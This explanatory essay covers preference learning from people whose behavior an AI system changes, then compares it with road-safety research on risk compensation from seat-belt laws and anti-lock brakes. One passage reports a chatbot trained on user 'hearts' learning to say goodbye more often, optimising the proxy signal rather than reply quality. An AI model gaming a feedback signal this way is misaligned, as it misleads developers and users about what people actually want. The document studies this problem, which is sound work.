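# Learning preferences from people whose behavior the system changes

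## How learning from people can change the people learned from

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, in order to act on it. A music service does this when it uses the songs a listener has finished to choose the next one. A company does it when it asks people which of two chat assistant replies they prefer and trains the assistant on their answers. The usual methods treat the person as fixed. But people change their behavior in response to what a system gives them, and the system then learns from the changed behavior. This cycle is called a feedback loop. Road-safety researchers have studied the human half of such loops for decades. They call it behavioral adaptation, which covers any change in what people do, helpful or harmful, that follows the introduction of a device, rule or system.

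### Statements, choices and ratings

The two main kinds of evidence about what people want are stated preferences, which people give when asked directly, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their actions (Ashton and Franklin, 2022, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*). Both can mislead, because people misreport what they want and are swayed by the wording of a question, and a choice shows only what someone preferred among the options on offer. A more basic problem is that, without further assumptions, behavior cannot determine both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it, according to a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann cited in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022). For example, an empty packet of biscuits doesn't show whether the person who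 finished it wanted them all or failed to stop.

A person's choices and their written instructions can be about equally useful for predicting what they will choose later. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between the lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instructions. The copy with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the person's later decisions, and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. When people had to pick one of the two agents, they did no better than chance at picking the one that would serve them better.

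The match can be looser outside the laboratory. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of personalized news, 77% of 698 users clicked most often on a category that was among their stated interests, but the overall pattern of clicks matched those interests only moderately. Some of the mismatch may come from the recommender, since readers can click only on what it shows them.

People's answers also vary when no system is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to an identical question 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to settle on a simpler rule, while others just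 varied. This random variation largely cancels out when thousands of ratings are averaged, but it makes it hard to tell whether any one person's preferences have changed.

### From ratings to a trained assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and then to imitate examples of good replies. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe what usually follows. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and from many such comparisons developers build a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score a system's outputs, whose scores then guide further training. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between two hidden scores, r(A) and r(B):

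P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73%. Fitting the model infers scores from choices, so if raters choose A 73% of the time, A ends up one point ahead. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score higher. They penalize it for straying far from the earlier version, because the reward model is imperfect and unrestrained training exploits its flaws.

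The score depends only on the prompt and the reply, and many of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey treat prompts as independent draws from a given distribution. These simplifications leave out the possibility that six months of using the assistant has changed the user.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company deploys a writing assistant in January. The assistant drafts emails and reports, and users can rate each reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

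People respond to an assistant by changing how they use it, as well as by rating it. They learn which requests work, stop making the ones that fail, and get used to the assistant's style. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), an account of how people and chatbots shape each other, describes users who learn which phrasings bring useful answers and how to work around the chatbot's limits, so when the chatbot adapts in turn, it is adapting to users who have already adapted to it.

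The company records the prompt, the reply and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It does not record the reason for the rating, and it gets no ratings from people who have left or who never rate. It then fits a reward model to the log, trains the assistant to score higher on that model, and deploys the result. The next log comes from people whom the previous version has already affected.

Companies do run this loop. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from the user. About 0.1% of replies did. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version trained most heavily on that signal drew 28% more hearts. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, against 0.7% for the baseline. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so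 hearts meant as a goodbye were logged as approval of the reply, and training made the chatbot say goodbye more often. The loop can also run quickly, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards, retrains the model, checks the result and deploys a new version as often as every five hours.

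A feedback loop does not always change the people in it. A service that shows a viewer only thrillers will learn only about thrillers, and its estimates can go wrong even if the viewer's taste stays the same. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) separates such cases from those in which the user's own state changes, and gives a toy model of the latter. In the model, a viewer's attention span in the next period is half the present one plus the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then doubles and stays there, watch time rises to 4 at once, then to 6, then 7, and gradually approaches 8. A recommender that treated watch time as quality would register several rounds of improvement, although the videos improved only once. Machine-learning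 researchers call prediction performative when, as here, deploying a model changes the data it predicts.

### Four readings of a changed rating

When ratings or clicks change after a system arrives, at least four things may have happened.

People's behavior may change because their circumstances have changed, even when their goals have not. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image using a randomly assigned image generator, either DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of DALL-E 3. People using the DALL-E 3 version that took their prompts largely as written came closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced about half of this gain (51%), and the rest came from people changing how they wrote prompts. Because the experiment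 fixed the goal, the new prompts cannot reflect new goals, though in an ordinary log they might appear to.

People may also rate things strategically, acting differently to influence what a system learns about them and so what it gives them next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and gave 750 participants different accounts of how it learned their taste. Participants who were told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half said that they behaved strategically on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked for fear of getting too many similar ones. The laboratory setting may have made participants more aware of the algorithm, but *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of feedback on recommendation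 feeds, also describes users who deliberately send signals to the system through ordinary actions that were once assumed to be unthinking.

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, rather than in how they act on the same wants. Franklin and colleagues argue that wants drive behavior, but that behavior often comes first and leads to new wants. Someone who accepts the assistant's brisk emails for convenience may eventually find their own old style fussy, and may be glad of the change. Ashton and Franklin stress that people have preferences about their own preferences, and they reserve the word "manipulation" for deliberate change by an outside party without the person's permission. Preference shifts are the hardest of the four to observe, because wants can only be measured through what a person says or does.

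Finally, the group of people a system learns from may change as some users leave. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, studied about 14,000 people who used a voice assistant on their smartphones, with human reviewers judging one interaction for each. Users who got an unhelpful response were an estimated 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned after about a day, when the gap was widest, and the gap faded within roughly a week. The study was not a randomized trial, so the estimate depends on whether the team adjusted for every factor that mattered. Even small losses can add up if they fall on the same group. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), a mathematical study of services that retrain on whoever uses them, gives the example of a service that predicts young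 customers' tastes badly. Those customers leave, so the service has less data on them and gives them less weight in later training.

### The same rise four times over

An example with invented numbers shows how little we can conclude from an average. In January, users approve 400 of the writing assistant's 500 emails and 200 of its 500 reports, so overall approval is 60%. Professional writers approve 50 of their 250 reports, and occasional writers approve 150 of their 250. In June, after retraining, users again approve 400 of 500 emails but now approve 300 of 500 reports, which raises overall approval to 70%.

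| Reading | What happened by June | June reports approved | June reports that January's users would sincerely have approved in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wants, new circumstances | The new version writes better reports | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Strategic behavior | Users approve 100 reports they dislike, believing that a thumbs-down makes the assistant overcautious | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
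| Preference shift | Users have come to like a style of report that they used to reject | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Changed mix of users | The professionals have stopped using it for reports, and occasional writers now request all 500 | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 |

The log contains the information in the third column but not the fourth. Splitting it by type of request does not help, since the results for emails and reports are the same in every row. Splitting it by user would show that the professionals had left, but in the other three rows the same people approve more of the same kind of reply. A reward model fitted to the combined ratings would push the next version in the same direction in all four rows, although January's users are getting more of what they wanted only in the first.

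This problem is harder in real records, where more things change at once. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automated classifier to judge from users' follow-up messages whether they were satisfied. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. In those months the models changed, many new people signed up, and the mix of tasks shifted. Between July 2024 and July 2025, technical help shrank from 12% of use to around 5%. Its ratio of good to bad interactions was below average, at 2.7, so this decline would tend to raise the overall ratio. Work with images and other media had the lowest ratio, at 1.7, and grew from 2% to just over 7% of use, which would tend to lower the overall ratio. Chatterji and colleagues also studied the growing share of messages unrelated to work.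 They compared people who had signed up at different times and found that most of the change had occurred within each group. The same comparison applied to satisfaction would test whether a changed mix of users explained the rise, but it would not separate better replies from changes in users' tastes.

### What road safety can add

Going beyond a list of possibilities requires cases in which someone predicted an outcome on the assumption that people would not respond, and someone then measured the error. Road safety has such cases. An engineer can estimate how much a seat belt cuts the risk of death in a crash of a given severity, multiply by the number of such crashes, and forecast the lives saved. The forecast holds only if belted drivers drive as they did before. Researchers later used casualty records to compare the outcome with the forecast, and Leonard Evans expressed the difference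 as a single number, the feedback parameter. Some of the difference may also come from the engineer misjudging the device or who would use it. Still, the records cover long periods and can count deaths and injuries instead of clicks. They are good enough to test strong claims such as risk homeostasis, Gerald Wilde's thesis that people return to a target level of danger.

The comparison is limited because a seat belt does not learn. It stays the same when drivers change their habits, whereas the next version of the writing assistant is partly a product of its users' changed habits. Road records can therefore show how people respond to a device, but not how a device learns from that response or whether the resulting errors grow or fade over rounds of retraining. They are also better evidence of changed behavior than of changed wants. A driver who brakes later because the brakes are better may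 still want the same thing as before, to arrive soon and safely.

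## Seat-belt laws and the dispute over risk homeostasis

Risk compensation is the tendency of people who feel safer to take more risk and so use up part of a safety gain. The idea is older than the seat belt. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before. A decade later, Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be some tendency to compensate, but saw no reason why it should always cancel the benefit exactly. Most of the dispute over seat belts has been about how much of the safety gain drivers use up, and whether they could use up all of it.

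### Two theories of what drivers do with a safer car

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that safety rules make accidents less harmful and so lead drivers to take more risks. Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that this argument treats risk as a price. Drivers want what Peltzman called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and time saved, and they pay for it with a higher chance of dying. A safer car lowers that price, and people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

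Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver chooses 10 units of driving intensity and that each unit adds 2 in a million to the yearly chance of death, for a total of 20 in a million. A seat belt halves the risk per unit to 1 in a million. If the driver changes nothing, the total risk falls to 10 in a million. If the driver moves up to 14 units, it falls to 14 in a million, a drop of 6 instead of the expected 10. At 20 units, the risk is the same as it was without the belt. Peltzman's theory allows any of these outcomes, because the choice depends on the driver's tastes. But the theory does imply that more intense driving puts pedestrians at greater risk, since the belt doesn't protect them. A driver who moves from 10 units to 14 is 40% more dangerous to pedestrians, even though the driver is safer than before.

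The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim. In his theory of risk homeostasis, drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, their target, and adjust their driving until the two match. Crashes affect perceived risk after a delay. If a belt makes driving feel safer, perceived risk falls below the target, drivers take more risk until the two match again, and the accident rate returns to its earlier level. The driver in the example always ends up at 20 units. In this theory, only a change in the target has a lasting effect, and Wilde proposed four ways to change it: reward safe acts, reward drivers who have not crashed, punish unsafe acts, and punish drivers who crash.

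Evidence of risk compensation does not by itself establish risk homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes the two. Risk compensation is observable behavior in which an act that lowers a danger encourages another that raises it, while risk homeostasis is a proposed psychological mechanism that would explain such behavior. The study found that people came closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this offset the mask's protection only partly at best.

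### The feedback parameter

Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, put the competing claims on one scale:

actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

The expected change is the engineer's forecast assuming drivers don't change their behavior, and f is the feedback parameter. The table applies the formula to a road system with 1,000 deaths a year and a device that should cut them by 10%.

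| f | Change in deaths | Deaths per year | What drivers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% fall | 880 | Become more careful |
| 0 | 10% fall | 900 | Not responded |
| −0.5 | 5% fall | 950 | Used up half of the gain |
| −1 | None | 1,000 | Used up all of it |
| −1.5 | 5% rise | 1,050 | Used up more than the device gave them |

Wilde's theory requires f to be −1 in the long run, while Peltzman's allows a range of values. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it presumes an explanation for the behavior it names, and because observed responses extend well beyond the range it suggests.

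For steel beams inside car doors, f is very close to 0, since most drivers do not know the beams are there. In an experiment at a closed junction, drivers judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The car's more powerful setting gave them an extra half-second of margin, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, so f was about −0.74. For painted crosswalks, f may be below −1. Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. Even allowing for their heavier use, the painted crosswalks were about twice as dangerous. Evans guessed that the paint made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful.

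### Why researchers count deaths outside the car

A seat-belt law can affect occupant deaths in two ways. Belts protect people in a crash, and any change in driving alters the number of crashes. If occupant deaths fall by less than forecast, drivers may have become more reckless, or the forecast may have been too high. A driver's belt does not protect pedestrians and cyclists, so it can affect them only by changing how the driver behaves. A rise in their deaths is therefore the usual test for risk compensation. The same reasoning could help with a system that learns from its users. An outcome that the system can affect only by changing what people do is better evidence of a behavioral response than the outcome the system was built to improve.

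One weakness of the test is that deaths outside the car also depend on how many people walk and cycle, which is rarely recorded. Another is that these deaths are much less common, so their number varies proportionally more by chance. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, put American deaths in the 1980s and 1990s at roughly 35,000 occupants and 5,000 non-occupants a year. This difference also makes percentages misleading, since an 8% fall in occupant deaths is 2,800 fewer deaths a year, while an 8% rise in non-occupant deaths is 400 more.

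### Peltzman's forecast and its critics

Peltzman studied rules from the mid-1960s that required American car manufacturers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. He modeled earlier death rates using alcohol, the share of young people, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend, then used those relationships to project later death rates and compared them with the actual rates up to 1972. Total deaths were no lower than projected. Deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased.

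The conclusion depends on the projection being right, and other researchers soon got different results. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and accounted for changes such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

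All of this is indirect evidence about belts, because the rules put belts into cars but did not make anyone wear them, and they introduced several other devices at the same time. Laws that required people to buckle up gave researchers a more clearly defined event to study.

### Britain in 1983

Britain made seat belts compulsory for drivers and front-seat passengers on January 31, 1983. Wearing rates rose from about 50% to 97% on motorways and from 25–30% to 90% on minor roads in built-up areas, according to official figures that Blakemore quotes in *Trial Goes Full Circle*. The law was introduced for a three-year trial, and the government asked two outside statisticians to assess its effects on all road users, including cyclists and pedestrians.

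Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, used monthly casualty counts from 1969 to the end of 1984. They modeled the trend and seasonal variation, allowed for traffic and petrol prices, and estimated how much the level of each series shifted when the law began. The number of car drivers killed or seriously injured fell by 23%. The number of pedestrians killed rose by 7.8%, and the number of cyclists killed rose by 13.4%.

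Critics of the law cite these last two figures most. When Harvey and Durbin counted serious injuries as well as deaths, they found a fall of half a percent for pedestrians and a rise of 5% for cyclists, and chance could explain both. An effect that appears only in deaths, the smaller and noisier count, is less convincing than one that also appears in the combined total, although faster driving might turn some serious injuries into deaths and leave that total flat. Harvey and Durbin neither ruled out risk compensation nor claimed to have found it, and they allowed that other factors might be at work. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* (1985) judged the changes among other road users to be within normal fluctuation.

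John Adams, a geographer at University College London, has argued since the early 1980s that the law moved danger from motorists to people outside cars. Adams's *Seat belts* relies mainly on the ratio of pedestrian and cyclist deaths to car-occupant deaths. After falling for decades, the ratio reached 0.81 in 1982, jumped to 1.00 in 1983 and did not drop below 0.81 again until 1989. The jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 19% fall in occupant deaths would produce the same jump even if nothing else changed.

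Adams has a better point about timing. Britain also began evidential breath testing in 1983, and most of the drop in driver deaths that year was among drivers over the alcohol limit. Breath testing may therefore have caused some of the reduction credited to seat belts. Fewer drunk drivers should also have meant fewer pedestrian deaths, which would make the recorded rise in pedestrian deaths harder to dismiss.

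One way around the problem is to compare vehicles that the law covered with vehicles that it exempted, since both used the same roads in the same year. Adams did so and found that covered vehicles accounted for a growing share of crashes that hurt pedestrians and cyclists. Shannon and Szatmari, in *Seat-belt legislation and risk homeostasis*, repeated the comparison, adjusting for road type, the victim's age and the distance vehicles traveled. Adjusting for distance removed part of the increase. Dulisse argued in 1997 that both analyses understated the effect because they included irrelevant data, and estimated that the number of injured pedestrians and cyclists rose by 7–13%. These are the strongest British results in favor of compensation, although they all concern a single law.

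The Isles Report, written inside Britain's transport department in 1981 and never published, examined belt laws in eight European countries and predicted that a British law would raise pedestrian injuries by 11%. Harvey and Durbin found that the number of pedestrians killed or seriously injured fell by half a percent, which does not support the prediction, but the 7.8% rise they found in pedestrian deaths is closer to it.

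By 2008 some of the law's defenders had accepted part of the critics' case. In an article that Adams quotes, Richard Allsop and colleagues wrote that extra deaths among vulnerable road users probably did accompany the law, and put its net saving in the first year at 164 lives. They thought the law worth keeping because it saved more people than it harmed. A minister had forecast in 1979 that it would save up to 1,000 lives a year, and a saving of 164 would make f about −0.84 against that forecast. Yet the 1985 paper found that the fall in front-seat deaths matched expectations, which would make f close to 0. The two values differ because they use different forecasts and count different people, so a value of f means little unless both are stated.

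### The American states

American states passed their laws at different times from the end of 1984, so researchers could compare states with a law to states that did not yet have one. Some laws allow primary enforcement, which means police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The others allow only secondary enforcement, which means police can issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else.

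*Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States* (Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan, 1988) compared monthly deaths among front-seat occupants with those among rear-seat passengers and people outside cars, from 1976 to mid-1986, in the first eight states to adopt seat-belt laws. Front-seat deaths fell. The economist William Evans (not the Evans of the feedback parameter) and John Graham (1991) pooled data from all 50 states for 1975 to 1987. They estimated that the laws cut occupant deaths by about 8%, in line with what engineers expected, and so rejected risk homeostasis. But they also estimated that in states with secondary enforcement, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

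Cohen and Einav had more years of data, 1983 to 1997, and records of how many people wore belts. People buckle up when driving is dangerous, and in a simple comparison, places and years with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. Earlier researchers had taken similar patterns as a sign of compensation. When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself over time, the association with non-occupant deaths disappeared or changed sign. They then used only the variation in belt use that the laws explained, assuming that politics rather than the death toll decided when a state passed its law. In this analysis, greater belt use reduced occupant deaths and had no detectable effect on non-occupant deaths. Accident counts for 17 states also gave no sign of more careless driving.

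Cohen and Einav nevertheless estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save only 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. They attribute the gap to the government's reliance on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from belt use among drivers in general. Someone who didn't know this might put the two estimates into Evans's formula, get an f between about −0.7 and −0.5, and wrongly conclude that reckless driving had cancelled more than half of the benefit.

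Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended them to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They used a newer estimator because the standard method can give misleading estimates when a law's effect varies between states or grows over time. Primary laws were associated with 5–9% fewer occupant deaths per mile driven. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the choice of model. Deaths among people outside the car showed no clear change in the main models.

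Some estimates did show a rise in non-occupant deaths. With data up to 1997, models of proportional change, which take the logarithm of the death rate, showed a rise of about 10% in states whose first law was primary. This rise weakened and lost statistical significance with data to 2019. Cohen and Einav had found a similar rise and called it unexplained. The newer estimator, also with logarithms, gave a rise of about 5% after secondary laws. When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed a significant rise after upgrades from secondary to primary enforcement.

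Compensation could explain any one of these results, but together they are odd because the rise is associated with a different kind of law in each type of model. Cohen and Einav found that a first law with primary enforcement raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, while an upgrade to primary enforcement raised it by about 13. If drivers compensate, such a first law should therefore produce the larger response, but the weighted models show no detectable response to it.

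A null result can also be too imprecise to rule out a large effect. In the main model to 2019, the margin of error for states whose first law was primary runs from a fall of about a fifth in non-occupant deaths to a rise of about an eighth, which is consistent with most of what Harvey and Durbin found. A simpler version that treats all primary laws alike is more informative, because it estimates a fall of about 7% and its margin of error allows a rise of no more than a few percent.

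### Why the British series and the American panels disagree

When a study covers a single national law, the law's effects are hard to separate from those of anything else that happened around the same time, such as the introduction of breath testing in Britain. A study of New Jersey alone has the same weakness. Asch and colleagues found in 1991 that deaths per accident fell after the state's law while the number of accidents rose, but they had no second law to check this against. Comparing states across dozens of laws passed over decades removes the effect of changes that reach states with and without a law alike, such as safer cars or a national campaign. This assumes that states did not pass laws just when their roads were changing for other reasons. Anderson and colleagues checked the years before each primary law and found no sign of diverging trends.

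Belt wearing also rose more in Britain, by 47 to 65 percentage points depending on the type of road, compared with about 22 points under an American primary law and about 11 under a secondary law. If compensation is proportional to the increase in belt use, the 7.8% rise in British pedestrian deaths implies a rise of roughly 3% under a primary law. The American panels are too noisy to detect that reliably, so a small response in both countries would fit most of the results.

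The increases that Evans and Graham found for pedestrians and cyclists in secondary-enforcement states are slightly larger than the British ones, even though belt use changed much less. That makes a cause other than the belts more likely in their case.

### Drivers with and without a belt

Population records of deaths don't show how people drove, but a few small experiments looked at driving directly. In a 1988 study, Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts around a track, some belted and some not. Drivers who began without a belt sped up after putting one on. In a 1994 study, Janssen observed habitual wearers and non-wearers on a 105-kilometer freeway route in the Netherlands. Non-wearers drove faster when required to wear a belt. In a follow-up, new wearers kept up the higher speeds and were more inclined to follow other cars closely.

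Leonard Evans disagreed with other studies. On a test track, drivers did not systematically change speed when they put on a belt or took one off, and in field observations drivers under a belt law behaved much as non-wearers would have. From these results and the match between forecast and observed deaths, Evans estimated that f for belt laws was between −0.1 and 0.2. Evans suggested that f could be slightly positive because fastening the belt may remind a driver that crashes happen.

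The experiments on speed do not settle whether more people die. A belted driver who goes slightly faster can still be much safer than before, and people may behave differently when they know a researcher is watching. But the experiments do establish that some people respond to the belt itself, particularly those who have just started wearing one. An average over a whole population could easily miss this response, since most people may not respond at all.

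### Is there a target level of risk?

Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries per head dropped sharply at once, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Planners had expected a temporary increase in crashes. Deaths also fell in Iceland after its own switch. In Wilde's terms, the change made the roads seem more dangerous than they were, so drivers took more care than they needed to, then relaxed as they learned the true level of danger.

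The episode is good evidence that drivers take more care when they feel less safe, but weaker evidence that they aim for a target level of risk. The same pattern would appear if the switch scared drivers and the fear then wore off. The switch also did not make driving permanently safer, so it cannot show whether drivers offset a permanent improvement by taking less care.

The American results on belt laws count heavily against Wilde. If drivers restore their old level of risk, the benefit of a law should fade as they adjust. Anderson and colleagues tracked occupant deaths around the date of each primary law. In their standard model, these deaths were 5.1% lower in the year the law took effect and 8.6% lower after four years or more. Deaths among pedestrians and other non-occupants would have to rise by more than half to cancel an 8% fall in occupant deaths, and even the studies most favorable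 to compensation found nothing close to that. A defender of Wilde could reasonably object that these rates are per mile, and that people may have responded to the extra safety by driving further. But nobody in this dispute has shown that belt laws led to enough extra driving to make up the difference.

Defenders of the theory could also argue that the laws lowered the target level of risk, perhaps by making people think about crashes. Elvik and other critics regard it as the theory's main fault that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their target, or provide a way to measure it apart from the accidents it is meant to explain. Defenders can therefore attribute a lasting fall in deaths to a lower target and a recovery to an unchanged one, so no casualty record could count against the theory. A related complaint is that Wilde defines homeostasis by the accident rate of a whole population,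 which reveals little about how any one driver adjusts.

Wilde answers that the theory has a practical implication, which is to give people a reason to want to be safer. Wilde cites companies that paid bonuses for working without accidents. At two mines the effect showed no sign of wearing off over time, and such schemes usually save more than twice what they cost. These results support the idea that motivation matters, but they do not show that safety equipment fails without it. A bonus for having no accidents also gives workers a reason not to report them.

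Adams similarly argues in *Pater knows best?* (2013) that the seat-belt law failed because it could compel drivers to buckle up but not to want more safety than they had chosen. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, called it "a stretch" to believe that people offset a forced gain in safety by taking more risk. Adams (2008) replied in *Myth Inflation* that the idea was becoming conventional wisdom among planners, and pointed to a British street-design manual that listed risk homeostasis among the things to consider. Wide acceptance is not evidence, but Adams made a better point in a letter the same year, *Seat Belts*, saying that the argument had moved on from whether compensation exists to how large it is in particular circumstances. Wilde's theory requires compensation to be complete, which it was not for seat belts, whereas Peltzman's requires only that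 it exist.

### When people compensate

James Hedlund, in a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, argued that how people respond to a safety measure depends on four conditions, which Vrolix summarizes. The first is visibility, because people do not compensate for a change they do not notice. The second is effect, since a measure has to alter either how the task feels or how safe the person feels. The third is motivation, meaning that people need some reason to behave differently, such as saving time. The fourth is control, meaning how much freedom people have to change their behavior. A driver can usually go faster because police enforce most traffic laws only loosely, while someone under close supervision may have no room to respond.

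Elvik thought that both Peltzman's and Wilde's theories were too vague to test. In 2004 he used earlier work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen to draw up six factors that should affect how much people adapt to a safety measure. Two overlap with Hedlund's: people should adapt more when the measure is easy to notice and when they can gain something by changing their behavior. The other four are more specific.

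- People adapt more if they were already adapting to the danger. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when someone widens it.
- They adapt more to a large engineering change than to a small one.
- They adapt more to a measure that prevents crashes than to one that makes crashes less harmful.
- They adapt more when a crash would do little material damage, which depends largely on the size of the vehicle.

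Seat belts probably have little effect on how people drive mainly because they soften crashes rather than prevent them. Drivers know they are wearing one, but the car steers and stops as before, and they learn nothing about the protection unless they crash. Lund and O'Neill suggested in 1986 that measures of this kind should have little effect on driving because drivers get no such feedback. Anti-lock brakes, by contrast, make a difference that drivers can feel the first time they brake on a wet road.

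By these criteria, an AI writing assistant is more like the brakes than the seat belt. Its users see every reply, the replies change how they do the task, relying on it can save them time, and usually nobody limits how they use it. Hedlund and Elvik were writing about road safety, and neither weighted the conditions, so their lists suggest that users will change their behavior a good deal but can't be used to estimate how much.

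## Trials and crash records for anti-lock brakes and driver assistance

Researchers can test risk compensation more directly with anti-lock brakes than with seat belts, because they have been able to assign the brakes to drivers at random. An engineer also forecast the brakes' benefit while most cars still lacked them, but the actual benefit was smaller, and after two decades of research nobody has fully explained why.

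### The device and the forecast

In an emergency, the average driver brakes too gently or so hard that the wheels lock. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead and the driver can't steer it. If the rear wheels lock, the car can spin. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second. The driver only has to press the pedal firmly and hold it down.

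Anti-lock brakes (ABS) did very well on the test track. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes tests that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, ran between 1988 and 1991. No vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line stops with four-wheel ABS switched on. With ABS switched off, vehicles swung out of line in 72 of 88 stops on wet road sealant, a very slippery surface. ABS shortened the typical stop by 5% on dry concrete and by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. It lengthened the stop by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels pile up stones that help slow the car. The drivers in these tests were all experts who knew what to expect.

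In 1986 Langwieder used German crash records to forecast that fitting ABS to every car would cut severe crashes by 10–15%. Such forecasts assumed that ABS would change only stopping distance and control during braking, according to *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* in Issues in Science and Technology. Langwieder's figure can therefore serve as the expected change in Evans's formula.

### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

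People who buy cars with ABS may differ from people who don't. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites German insurance data in which cars with ABS crashed more often than similar cars without it, possibly because riskier drivers chose them. A trial in Munich in the 1980s avoided this problem by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars that were identical except for ABS.

The two groups had different kinds of crashes but about the same number. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, whose findings Vrolix summarizes, also found that the taxi drivers with ABS drove faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and more often braked very hard. They created more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

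The forecast 10–15% reduction was for severe crashes, so the unchanged total number of crashes does not establish that f is −1, the value that risk homeostasis requires. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Leonard Evans interpreted the trial as showing a net reduction in harm, because the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were milder than the ones it prevented. Another year of records from the same taxi company showed no difference in severity, which casts doubt on his interpretation. Those records also showed more crashes among the ABS taxis on slippery roads, where the brakes can help most.

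Norwegian researchers later filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport. According to Vrolix, taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, and taxis without it by 2.8 seconds, a difference of about 13 meters at 80 kilometers per hour. The researchers did not assign the brakes at random, so the drivers or their cars may have differed in other ways. But the result agrees with the Munich trial, where random assignment makes causes other than the brakes unlikely.

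Taxi drivers are unusual, though. They drive all day, come to know their brakes well, and gain from arriving sooner.

### Practice on a closed course

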